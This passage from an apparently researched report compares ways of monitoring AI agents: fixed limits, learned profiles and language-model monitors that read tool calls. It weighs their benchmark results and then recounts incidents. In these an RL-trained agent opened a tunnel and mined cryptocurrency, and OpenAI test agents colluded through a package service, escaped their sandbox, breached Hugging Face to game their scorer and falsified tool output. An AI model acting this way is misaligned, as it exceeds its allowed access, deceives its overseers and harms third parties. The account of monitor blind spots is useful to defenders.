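*AgentSpy* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence at a coarser level. Its monitoring system summarises each run of an agent as a graph of the commands, files and hosts that it touched. These graphs distinguished runs of different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons, so agents seem to leave a recognisable signature for each task. But distinguishing two tasks is easier than distinguishing a good run from a bad run of the same task. The system also found unrelated activity in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests, which suggests that oddities are common in normal runs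 too.

### TraceAegis

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis to profile the tool calls of a single agent. It gets the order, arguments and replies of the calls from a gateway's logs, so it needs no access to the model or its instructions. One of their two test agents is a hospital assistant that looks up symptom keywords, uses a tool to match them to departments, and fetches a checklist from each department.

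TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels according to the order of past calls. The keyword lookup is at the top, the department recommendation is below it, and the 18 department tools are at the bottom. Tools on the same level may run in any order. TraceAegis then splits each trace into short units that run down the levels. The trace for a patient with ankle pain and low mood splits into one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry, and either visit can come first.

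Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges rules that have the same sequence of tools. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the new conditions match the stored rule. The second check is fairly lenient because one matching symptom in a group is enough.

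Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones for each of two agents, the hospital assistant and a purchasing assistant. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the rest had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.965 on the hospital agent and 0.932 on the purchasing agent. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) Without the profile, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842.

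On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 detected all 150 traces with unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 with wrong content. Removing the levels lowered the F1 score on the hospital agent from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules for several departments were mixed together.

About half the traces in the test that produced these scores were abnormal, according to an audit by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). With that proportion, the precision and recall imply false alarms on about 3% of the harmless hospital traces and 7% of the harmless purchasing traces. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 abnormal sequences that the company's own testers had planted, but the researchers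 gave no false-positive rate for this trial.

TraceAegis derives its rules from one agent's normal traces, and in that sense it is a profile. But its first check is closer to a list of permitted sequences than to a statistical description, and its second reads the content of the calls. New data can add to the links it learns between tools but never remove one, so a harmful sequence in the training traces would remain acceptable. All three agents followed a set workflow. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticises the method for needing labelled templates for each scenario, which would be hard to supply for a coding agent with open-ended tasks.

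### Trajectory Guard

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network to check whether a sequence of steps makes sense for a task. One part, a recurrent autoencoder, reads the steps one at a time, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from those numbers. Because it was trained on good sequences, it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error is a sign of an anomaly. A second part compares the compressed steps with the task description, because an orderly plan may be for a different task.

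Training minimised the sum of two errors:

*L* = *L*_match + 0.5 × *L*_reconstruction

The first term is large when a task is no closer to its own steps than to steps from other tasks. On validation data, combining both terms gave an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

The training set had 5,752 good sequences from two public collections, one of customer-service tasks and one of harmless tool calls. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good sequences. In one example, the request was for new music releases and a rock chart, and GPT-5 added steps that closed the music app and opened a podcast app. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the customer-service tasks and 0.94 on the tool calls. It took 32 milliseconds per sequence on a modest graphics processor, while the language models tested as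 judges took 557 to 892 milliseconds. The best judge had a slightly higher F1 score on the two collections combined, 0.95 against 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

At that speed, a monitor could check a plan before the agent carries it out. The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Based on Advani's figures, Trajectory Guard flagged roughly one in ten good sequences in the customer-service collection and one in 25 in the other. It caught 86% and 92% of the anomalies in two outside collections of attacks and failures, but those contained no harmless sequences, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, and coding agents routinely take far more than ten steps. The score probably fell because 128 numbers are too few to describe a long plan.

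Trajectory Guard is only partly a profile of normal behaviour. The network learned from good sequences, but Advani chose the alarm threshold using artificial anomalies from GPT-5, which also produced the anomalies in the main test. The network also learned what plans look like across many tasks and agents, so it has no information about what is unusual for a particular agent.

### Many kinds of normal

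Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept closer to the original idea in *Skynet*. Their detector represents each run as a graph of connected steps, which a neural network converts into a point in a mathematical space. They grouped the points from 4,494 harmless runs into 150 clusters, each representing one kind of normal work. A new run's score is its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre. They set the threshold using only the harmless runs.

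The detector wrongly flagged 0.89% of the harmless test runs and caught 89% of 808 attacked or failed runs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 clusters with a single centre, its recall fell by about a third. This is good evidence that a single average describes agents poorly, and it may explain much of the trouble simple profiles have with test runs and builds.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that training never involves attacks needs some qualification, because they trained on deliberately damaged copies of harmless runs and chose the kinds of damage (a step by the wrong agent, data from the wrong source, a broken handover, an endless retry) with known failures in mind. The harmless and abnormal runs also came largely from different collections, so some of the separation between them may reflect where they were recorded.

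They also tested TraceAegis on the same data. Its recall was 96% on one collection of attacks and 35% on another, but they gave it their own graphs as input, which may have hurt its performance. Their own detector did worst on the second collection, with a recall of 83%. It had particular trouble with instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, because the resulting runs looked much like normal ones.

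### What cloud providers advise

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a simpler kind of profile. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data for each agent before relying on a baseline. The suggested measures include how often the agent picks each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it uses, and how often it passes a task to a person. AWS's monitoring product then draws a band around the expected value of each measure and adjusts the band as behaviour changes. AWS advises updating the baseline from a rolling window of a week for agents that developers are still modifying, and a month or longer for stable agents.

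Two weeks of hourly data is 336 measurements, which is plenty for estimating one mean and one standard deviation. But if Monday mornings have their own pattern, the profile has to distinguish hours of the week, and it would need much more data because two weeks contain only two Monday mornings.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends tracking different metrics for different agents. A customer-support agent might be tracked by how much email it sends and how often it retrieves data across customers, and a coding agent by how many commits it makes and commands it runs. If an alarm is severe enough, the AWS customer's systems should first save a copy of the agent's state, then revoke its credentials, and then notify the workflows that depend on it.

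This advice comes from the monitoring product's vendor, and neither page reports a measured comparison with fixed limits, despite a claim that adaptive bands cause fewer false alarms. AWS considers fixed limits good at catching obvious breakages and warns only against relying on them alone.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), also combines fixed limits with learned profiles. It enforces fixed rules in the kernel and learns from the audit log which kinds of request each agent normally makes, and in which parts of the system. A request of a new kind or in a new place raises an alarm. The profile also includes the number of requests that fixed rules at the gateway refuse, and a sudden rise in that number raises an alarm too, because the design treats it as a strong sign that someone is trying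 to hijack the agent.

### The four hours under a profile

If the invented company replaced its fixed limits with a profile that raises an alarm at three standard deviations, the thresholds would be 240 processes and 50 MB of outbound traffic an hour.

| Hour | Distance from the agent's mean | Alarm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Processes: (520 − 120) / 40 = 10 deviations | Yes | False alarm on a legitimate test run |
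| B | Traffic: (60 − 20) / 10 = 4 deviations | Yes | Transfer to an unfamiliar host caught |
| C | Processes and traffic ordinary | Only if the profile includes reads of the key | Caught or missed, depending on the measures |
| D | Processes and traffic ordinary | No | Deletion of the wrong records missed |

The learned profile improves on the fixed limits in hour B, because those limits allowed up to 200 MB. Its advantage over a tighter hand-set cap is that nobody had to work out the right number for this agent or revise it when the traffic changed.

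The false alarm in hour A has a much higher score than the real one in hour B, so an analyst who started with the largest deviation would investigate the test run before the stolen data. The company could reduce this problem with separate profiles for editing and testing. If full test runs averaged 500 processes with a standard deviation of 50, hour A would be only 0.4 standard deviations from the mean. The monitor would then have to identify the current task, as it would with a separate fixed limit for each task, or find the groups in past data, as Zhang and colleagues did.

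In hour C, the three-deviation rule fails even if the company counts reads of the key. The agent has never read the key, so the mean and standard deviation are both zero and the formula divides by zero. The sensible fix is to alert on any first occurrence, which gives the same result as the fixed limit of zero. A profile could extend this protection to sensitive files that nobody thought to list, but it would also raise many false alarms, because a coding agent opens new files all the time and most of them are harmless.

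Hour D passes because the agent deleted an ordinary number of records with a tool it often uses. A profile of the tool calls would do little better. Although past traces can show that back pain doesn't normally lead to psychiatry, they contain no information about which customer asked for a deletion today.

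## The case for reading the content of actions

In hour D, the invented company's agent deleted the wrong customer records, and neither the fixed limits nor the profile raised an alarm. Suppose a support worker had asked it to delete test accounts 4417, 4418 and 4419, and it called the permitted deletion tool three times with 4471, 4472 and 4473, which belong to paying customers. A correct run would have used the same tool, made the same number of calls and produced the same traffic. Only the arguments would have differed, and they are wrong only because they don't match the worker's request.

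Supporters of a third approach conclude that a monitor has to read each tool call's arguments and reply, along with the assigned task. The monitor is often a second language model, because people write requests in ordinary language. A short program could compare three account numbers, but if the worker had written "remove the accounts from last week's demo", the monitor would need the reply to an earlier database lookup to identify the accounts. Even a perfect monitor would miss the error if the worker had typed the wrong numbers, because the deletion would match the request.

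Reading content can also help explain alarms from other monitors. In hour A, a request to run the full test suite explains the 520 processes. In hour B, the tool call that sent the 60 MB may show whether the file was a software build for a customer or a customer list. In hour C, a reader could check whether the task required the production key, though most companies would want to know that the agent had read it either way.

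### From a system call to a purpose

Agents with different purposes can make the same system calls. Zheng and colleagues point out that a system-level monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing a malicious one, since in both cases a process writes to a file. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what an agent is trying to do and what the system records.

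A monitor that reads only tool calls also has a gap, since it has the text of the calls but may miss many of their effects. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a kernel-level tracking system for agents, notes that an application's trace can omit the work of generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes.

AgentSight joins the two records as described earlier, then passes the result to a second language model, which is prompted to act as a security analyst and returns a written analysis with a confidence score. In the staged README attack, this model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal of building a C project and gave a high-confidence attack score. The kernel events alone would have been much weaker evidence, because ordinary programs read the stolen file, `/etc/passwd`, all the time to look up user names, and builds often open network connections.

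In another test, a research agent kept calling a web-search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. A count of calls could have caught this loop, but the second model also identified its cause. Zheng and colleagues present these as case studies and give no recall or false-positive rate for the second model.

AgentSight matches requests to effects by time and by name, so it could also mismatch them when an agent starts a slow job or does several things at once. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a newer system that creates a label in the kernel when it captures a prompt, and makes the label travel with the resources the agent touches. This should make the link between request and effect depend less on timing, but a person or program still has to judge whether the effect suits the request.

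### Which decisions need context

Errico's AARM specification sorts an agent's actions into four groups, according to how much a monitor must know to decide about them:

| Kind of action | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Always block | Deleting a production database |
| Normally allowed | Block if the context shows a mismatch with the request | Emailing an outsider just after reading customer data |
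| Normally denied | Allow if the context shows that the user wanted it | Deleting records after the user asked to "clean up my test data" |
| Unclear | Hold until more information arrives | Changing a credential outside the usual maintenance window |

A kernel sensor can handle only the first row by itself, so Errico recommends it as a backstop, and the specification doesn't let a vendor claim compliance for a product that relies on kernel monitoring alone. This criticism of fixed limits is narrow, because Errico still wants flat prohibitions to apply in every context, so that no text planted in a document can cause the monitor to make an exception.

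The second row refines Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file. His monitor would block every later message, while Errico's would block only those that don't fit the request. This lets the agent do more legitimate work, but the rule is no longer exact, because the monitor has to estimate whether a message fits. One method Errico proposes is to convert the request and each action into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and measure the distance between them.

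His example is an agent that a user has asked to help prepare for a client meeting. It looks up the client, reads their emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, searches for the competitor and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. Every step has a plausible reason, and no attacker is involved, but the agent moves further and further from the request. Legitimate work can also move far from the original request. A coding agent that starts with a broken login page may legitimately end up in a mail server's configuration. AARM is a specification, so it sets out what a monitor must do but does not measure how often these judgements would be right.

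### A test of metadata against content

The most direct comparison comes from Sultan Zavrak of Duzce University, whose *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* tested the same kinds of detector with and without the content of tool calls. His main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *S*_a is the score a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session and *S*_h the score it gives a randomly chosen harmless one, then

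AUROC = P(*S*_a > *S*_h) + ½ P(*S*_a = *S*_h)

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks sessions. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that ranks every attacked session above every harmless one scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold or the base rate, so it doesn't show the number of false alarms per day or the precision.

Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. He used 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments of a tool call and the reply. In the rest, the attacker changed only one of the two. The metadata detector received the name of each tool, a hash of the arguments (a number computed from their text) and the length of the reply. The content detector received embeddings of the arguments and replies.

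He also compared two ways of dividing the data. A random split can put sessions of the same task in both the training set and the test set, while a task-disjoint split keeps each task in one set only. With one type of neural network, the AUROC scores were:

| Input | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The random split inflated the metadata result by about 26 percentage points, but the content result by only 10. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which tools go with each training task and score well without learning much about attacks. On the random split alone, metadata would have seemed nearly good enough.

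The type of detector mattered much less than its input. Another neural network scored 0.917 with content and 0.640 with metadata. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, also scored 0.917 with content. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored highest at 0.975. It caught 93% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

But the results were poor for the kind of error in hour D. In a breakdown of one run, a content detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and replies, 82% of those that changed only replies, and 37% of the 57 that changed only arguments. Zavrak attributes the low figure to the fact that replacing a single value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding. His detectors also had no access to the user's request, so they could flag an unusual call but could not check whether it named the right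 customer. The study supports reading content in general, but a monitor also needs access to the user's request to catch the error in hour D.

### How far the result extends

Zavrak's metadata were tool names, argument hashes and reply lengths. They did not include process counts, outbound traffic, destinations or file accesses, so the score of 0.64 is weak evidence about the monitors in the previous two sections. The attacks also favoured monitors that read content, because most of them replaced text inside a tool call and left the choice of tools alone. The result may not apply to other kinds of attack, such as one that starts a hundred hidden processes.

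A content detector might also have partly learned one model's writing style, because all the attacked sessions came from that model, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak confirmed that the metadata could not identify the model, but he could not rule out that the content could. He trained his detectors on labelled attacks, so the study doesn't establish how well reading content catches misbehaviour nobody foresaw.

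Performance was lower on his second dataset, ATBench, where sessions were short and the attacks were subtler. The four classical classifiers scored between 0.73 and 0.78. The best of them missed 39% of the attacked sessions and flagged 21% of the harmless ones.

Abbasi and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained detectors on synthetic sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. None ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance, including a detector that read the full text of every step and scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. That high score probably came from learning the fixed wording of AgentDojo's attacks. AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor trained on neither dataset, did transfer between them, so the weakness may lie more in learning from examples of attacks than in reading content.

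Spencer King and colleagues test low-level evidence more fairly in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent in isolated containers, keeping both the system calls and the agent's transcript. Their kernel detectors could separate attacks from harmless work without the transcript, using 57 measures such as the rate of each system call and the number of different files and addresses. Combining these measures with evidence from the tools and transcript generally gave better results than either source alone, and each source was effective against some kinds of attack that were hard to detect with the other.

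In one of King and colleagues' scenarios, a user installs a tool package that someone has tampered with. The agent calls the tool for a legitimate purpose and gets a normal reply, while the package's code reads a credentials file and sends it to an attacker. The theft doesn't appear in the call or the reply, so someone reading them would find nothing wrong, but a kernel sensor records both the file access and the network connection. On the most useful kernel measures, however, the median attacked session looked much like the median harmless one, and the difference was mostly in the highest tenth of values. The results therefore support reading content in addition to low-level monitoring, not instead of it.

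### A model trained to read traces

A content reader can be a general-purpose language model with suitable instructions or a smaller model trained for the job. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the second kind, which reads the task and the steps so far, detects whether something has gone wrong, and identifies the first bad step. The agent's software could then retry from just before the error instead of repeating the whole task.

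To get training data, the researchers started with good traces and damaged one step in each, for example by inserting a reasoning error, calling the wrong tool, adding a pointless loop, or signaling that the task was finished and having the agent carry on. A language model then wrote the steps that would follow. This produced 31,742 bad traces, each paired with its original. The researchers could label the type and location of each error because they had inserted it themselves. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type label 96% of the time and the location label 95% of the time.

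They used most of these traces to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, and kept a tenth for testing:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Exact error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

Training clearly helped, especially in locating the error. When the researchers left one of the five kinds of work out of training and tested on it, TrajAD detected errors almost as well as with full training, though the share it located exactly fell from 53% to 38%. This suggests that it had learned something general about broken traces.

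The results are weaker evidence for a security monitor. Half the test traces were bad, and about one verdict in six was wrong. The errors in the bad traces were artificial procedural mistakes, not attacks or attempts to hide something. All the untrained models were small, so the comparison doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that general-purpose language models can't do this work. TrajAD reads the agent's written reasoning along with its actions, which is risky if that reasoning is mistaken or misleading.

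### Statistics first, reading second

Reading every session in full takes a lot of computation, so some systems use simpler statistical checks to choose which ones to read. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection works this way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, Google unveiled it in April 2026 as a system that combines statistical models with a language model that acts as a judge. In September it was in private preview, open to customers who applied.

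Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. Statistical and small machine-learning models check all traffic for outliers. A language model examines the sessions they flag and writes a verdict with an explanation. A third layer can inspect individual tool calls and their arguments. The service works on logs, separately from the running agent, so it adds no delay.

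Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, with a different starting point each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and no explicit rule is broken. The first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The language model then analyses the exchange, identifies systematic scraping, and reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting how often the user can call the tool and restricting bulk access to the inventory.

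Here the content reader explains an alarm that a count has already raised. A fixed limit on calls per session could also have caught the scraping, but without explaining it. The verdict may also depend on facts outside the trace, since a warehouse manager checking stock could make the same request. The 95% figure is the system's own estimate, and Google's overview gives no measured recall or false-positive rate.

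A layered system also can't catch what its first layer doesn't select. If the first layer selects a share *r*₁ of the bad sessions and the reader recognises a share *r*₂ of those, the recall of the whole system is

*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂

If the first layer sends 60% of the bad sessions to the reader (*r*₁ = 0.6) and the reader catches 90% of those (*r*₂ = 0.9), the system catches 54% of all bad sessions. Even a perfect reader would raise this only to 60%. Hour D is the best argument for reading content, but its counts were ordinary, so a first layer that looks for unusual activity would probably never send it to the reader.

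The company could avoid this by choosing sessions by what is at stake. A hand-written rule could send every deletion of customer records to the reader, even if the hour looked ordinary. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an existing system, AgentSentinel, that similarly combines rules with a language model. The model uses the task and the system trace to assess sensitive tool calls. This approach works as long as someone can list the sensitive tools, which is easier than listing every way to misuse them.

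### What reading costs

Delay matters most when the monitor holds an action until it has finished reading it. The language-model judges in Advani's test took roughly 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per sequence. For an agent making 200 tool calls a minute, 0.6 seconds per call would add two minutes of waiting to each minute of work. Reading the action afterwards avoids the wait, but the customer records in hour D would already be gone. Google's customers can use a finding to block later tool calls, which would help stop a long scraping session but not a single bad deletion.

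The computation required depends on how much of the trace the model rereads. If it reads the whole trace so far after every step, a session of 100 steps requires it to read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. Checking after every tenth step reduces this to 550, but up to nine actions may follow a mistake before the next check. Raw kernel records would require much more reading, since King and colleagues' sessions averaged about 3,500 system events each. AgentSight reduces the amount to read by merging events. Its second model runs separately from the agent, so the small slowdown that Zheng and colleagues measured doesn't reflect the computation used for reading.

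Privacy may rule out content reading. Google's detector requires customers to log the text of prompts and responses, which can include medical details, trade secrets or passwords. The log then becomes a target for attackers. Zavrak accepts that where an organisation restricts access to content, his much weaker metadata detector may be the only option. But *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) warns that even with content logging turned off, an employer could try to use a gateway's records to infer which employees often ask about health or self-harm.

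A language model can also misread a trace, and an attacker can try to cause this. Suppose a web page contains an instruction for a coding agent to upload a file, along with a false claim that the security team has approved the transfer. A monitor that reads the page could be misled by the same claim as the agent. AARM treats tool replies as untrusted but assumes that the monitor is trustworthy, which is hard to defend if the monitor is a language model reading those replies. AlignmentCheck avoids some of this exposure by reading the user's request and the agent's actions but not the replies. In hour D, however, a monitor without the replies might be unable to identify the test accounts.

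## What set off the alarms in real incidents

In two incidents outside staged tests, the first alarms about AI agents came from general security tools for networks and servers, not from monitors built for agents. Both incidents happened on developers' own research computers. In one, a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. In the other, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

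### ROME and the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes training an AI agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. ROME practised tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments with restricted network access. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

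The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as badly configured network controls or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. They also found in the logs that ROME had started the actions behind the traffic. In the most striking episode, it opened a tunnel through which an outside machine could have reached the server. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt included instructions to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it.

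This incident is good evidence for limits on effects. The firewall caught forbidden traffic even though the team hadn't expected its own agent to cause any. But the alarm didn't identify the cause. The team found it only by matching network events to tool calls, and AgentSight does something similar automatically. Without a record of the tool calls, the team might have kept looking for an intruder.

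*Let It Flow* doesn't give the number of alarms or episodes, or how long the mining had gone on before the first alarm. The team's harness could also detect loops and intercept destructive commands, and the sandbox manager tracked the resources each sandbox used, but the paper mentions no alarm from either. A limit on processor use might not have helped, because graphics processors are normally busy during training.

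The researchers describe the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The timestamps are strong evidence that ROME's tool calls caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence about why ROME made them. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to Axios's request for comment.

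### OpenAI's first alarms

OpenAI published the fullest account of the second case, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August 2026. Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

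Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On May 12, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and more notes followed until the service became a message board. By May 26, agents had found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this around that time, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists that observation among the signs OpenAI missed.

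The first automatic alert in OpenAI's account came on June 27, when a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders diagnosed the cause largely correctly, tracing the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

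OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one likely reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, so a port sweep from them is less surprising than one from an accounting server. Knowing an agent's task can help an analyst dismiss a false alarm, as with the test run in hour A, but it can also make a real warning look routine.

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI's report is inconsistent about what happened next. According to the main text, a monitoring alert went off on July 5, but according to the table of events, responders noticed unusual activity while restoring the service. They then found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it had found and told Artifactory's developer about the vulnerability.

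Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again, this time through a different flaw. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood its importance. The company had treated the earlier incident as a server compromise and repaired the server, but the agents' behaviour hadn't changed.

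### How Hugging Face noticed

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, an agent got confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. Agents began running commands on these servers that afternoon. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the company's anomaly-detection system with finding the intrusion. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in security data. A correlation between several signals, which the company doesn't identify, exposed the intrusion. Because anomaly detection and language-model reading worked together, the incident isn't a test of either approach alone.

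The agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after Hugging Face's security staff had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was nearly 58 hours after the first disclosure of data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend may therefore have slowed the response, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first signal.

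Hugging Face also had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. It used language models to reconstruct the timeline in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's later observation that attacks by language-model agents increase the volume of evidence defenders must interpret. Even after an early alarm, a company can lose time if it can't interpret the records quickly.

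Hugging Face may have found the intrusion sooner partly because its servers had narrower jobs. A machine that prepares datasets for display has little reason to collect credentials for other systems, so doing this should stand out. But in a research environment full of agents told to hack, almost any single suspicious event has an innocent explanation. Neither company has published the data needed to check this.

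### How OpenAI found out

On July 17, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls, which are requests to services that manage accounts and permissions. The calls involved Artifactory's accounts and were part of a later wave of activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says its agents' activity against those systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. So the alert that led OpenAI to the breach was triggered by separate activity, six days after the intrusion had ended.

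OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on July 20 by comparing evidence. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would have had much less evidence to compare. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

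Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. She also points out that OpenAI omitted the agents' exact prompt from its report. The prompt could help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from their instructions.

### Two weeks without an alarm

OpenAI's account includes no alert between July 5 and July 19. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the scale of what happened in that time more clearly. METR is a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

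OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and had quickly worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how they had got those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

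The agents wrote their messages into the names of folders on Artifactory, using only the permissions they needed to install packages. In the first few hours, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages. If someone had thought to count new folders, a total across the whole service might have caught this. A count for each agent would have revealed less, since the 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages over five days, an average of about 58 each.

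OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent then found a route through Artifactory. OpenAI mentions no alarm from the blocked attempt. A monitor that counted refusals, like the Kubernetes design described earlier, could have raised a warning if enough such attempts had been blocked.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. It had used them mainly on agents doing internal coding work, and much less on research runs like ExploitGym. These tests also ran without the production safeguards that OpenAI says would have flagged many of the agents' actions. OpenAI was barely reading content in these runs, so the lack of alarms doesn't show that reading content fails.

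In its later analysis, the company found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. A monitor with limited capacity could therefore reasonably prioritize agents that have spent a long time on a task no model has solved.

METR's work doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account of the alarms. The investigation focused on July 7 to 13, and its agreed scope excluded how well safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in its report. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

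The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports in a summary with the same title that agents had deliberately falsified tool output in more than 96 transcripts, or over 7%. The examples the team found were small tests that were easy to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use.

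### Fixed rule or learned baseline?

| Alarm | Signal | Type of rule | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, date not given | Firewall policy violations | Probably fixed, at least in part | Team suspected a fault or an intruder |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Port sweep | Not disclosed | Staff let the run continue |
| OpenAI, July 5 | Outage, followed by an alert or a responder's observation | Not disclosed | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed |
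| Hugging Face, by July 13 | Several correlated signals | Anomaly detection with a language model, details not disclosed | Staff cut network access |
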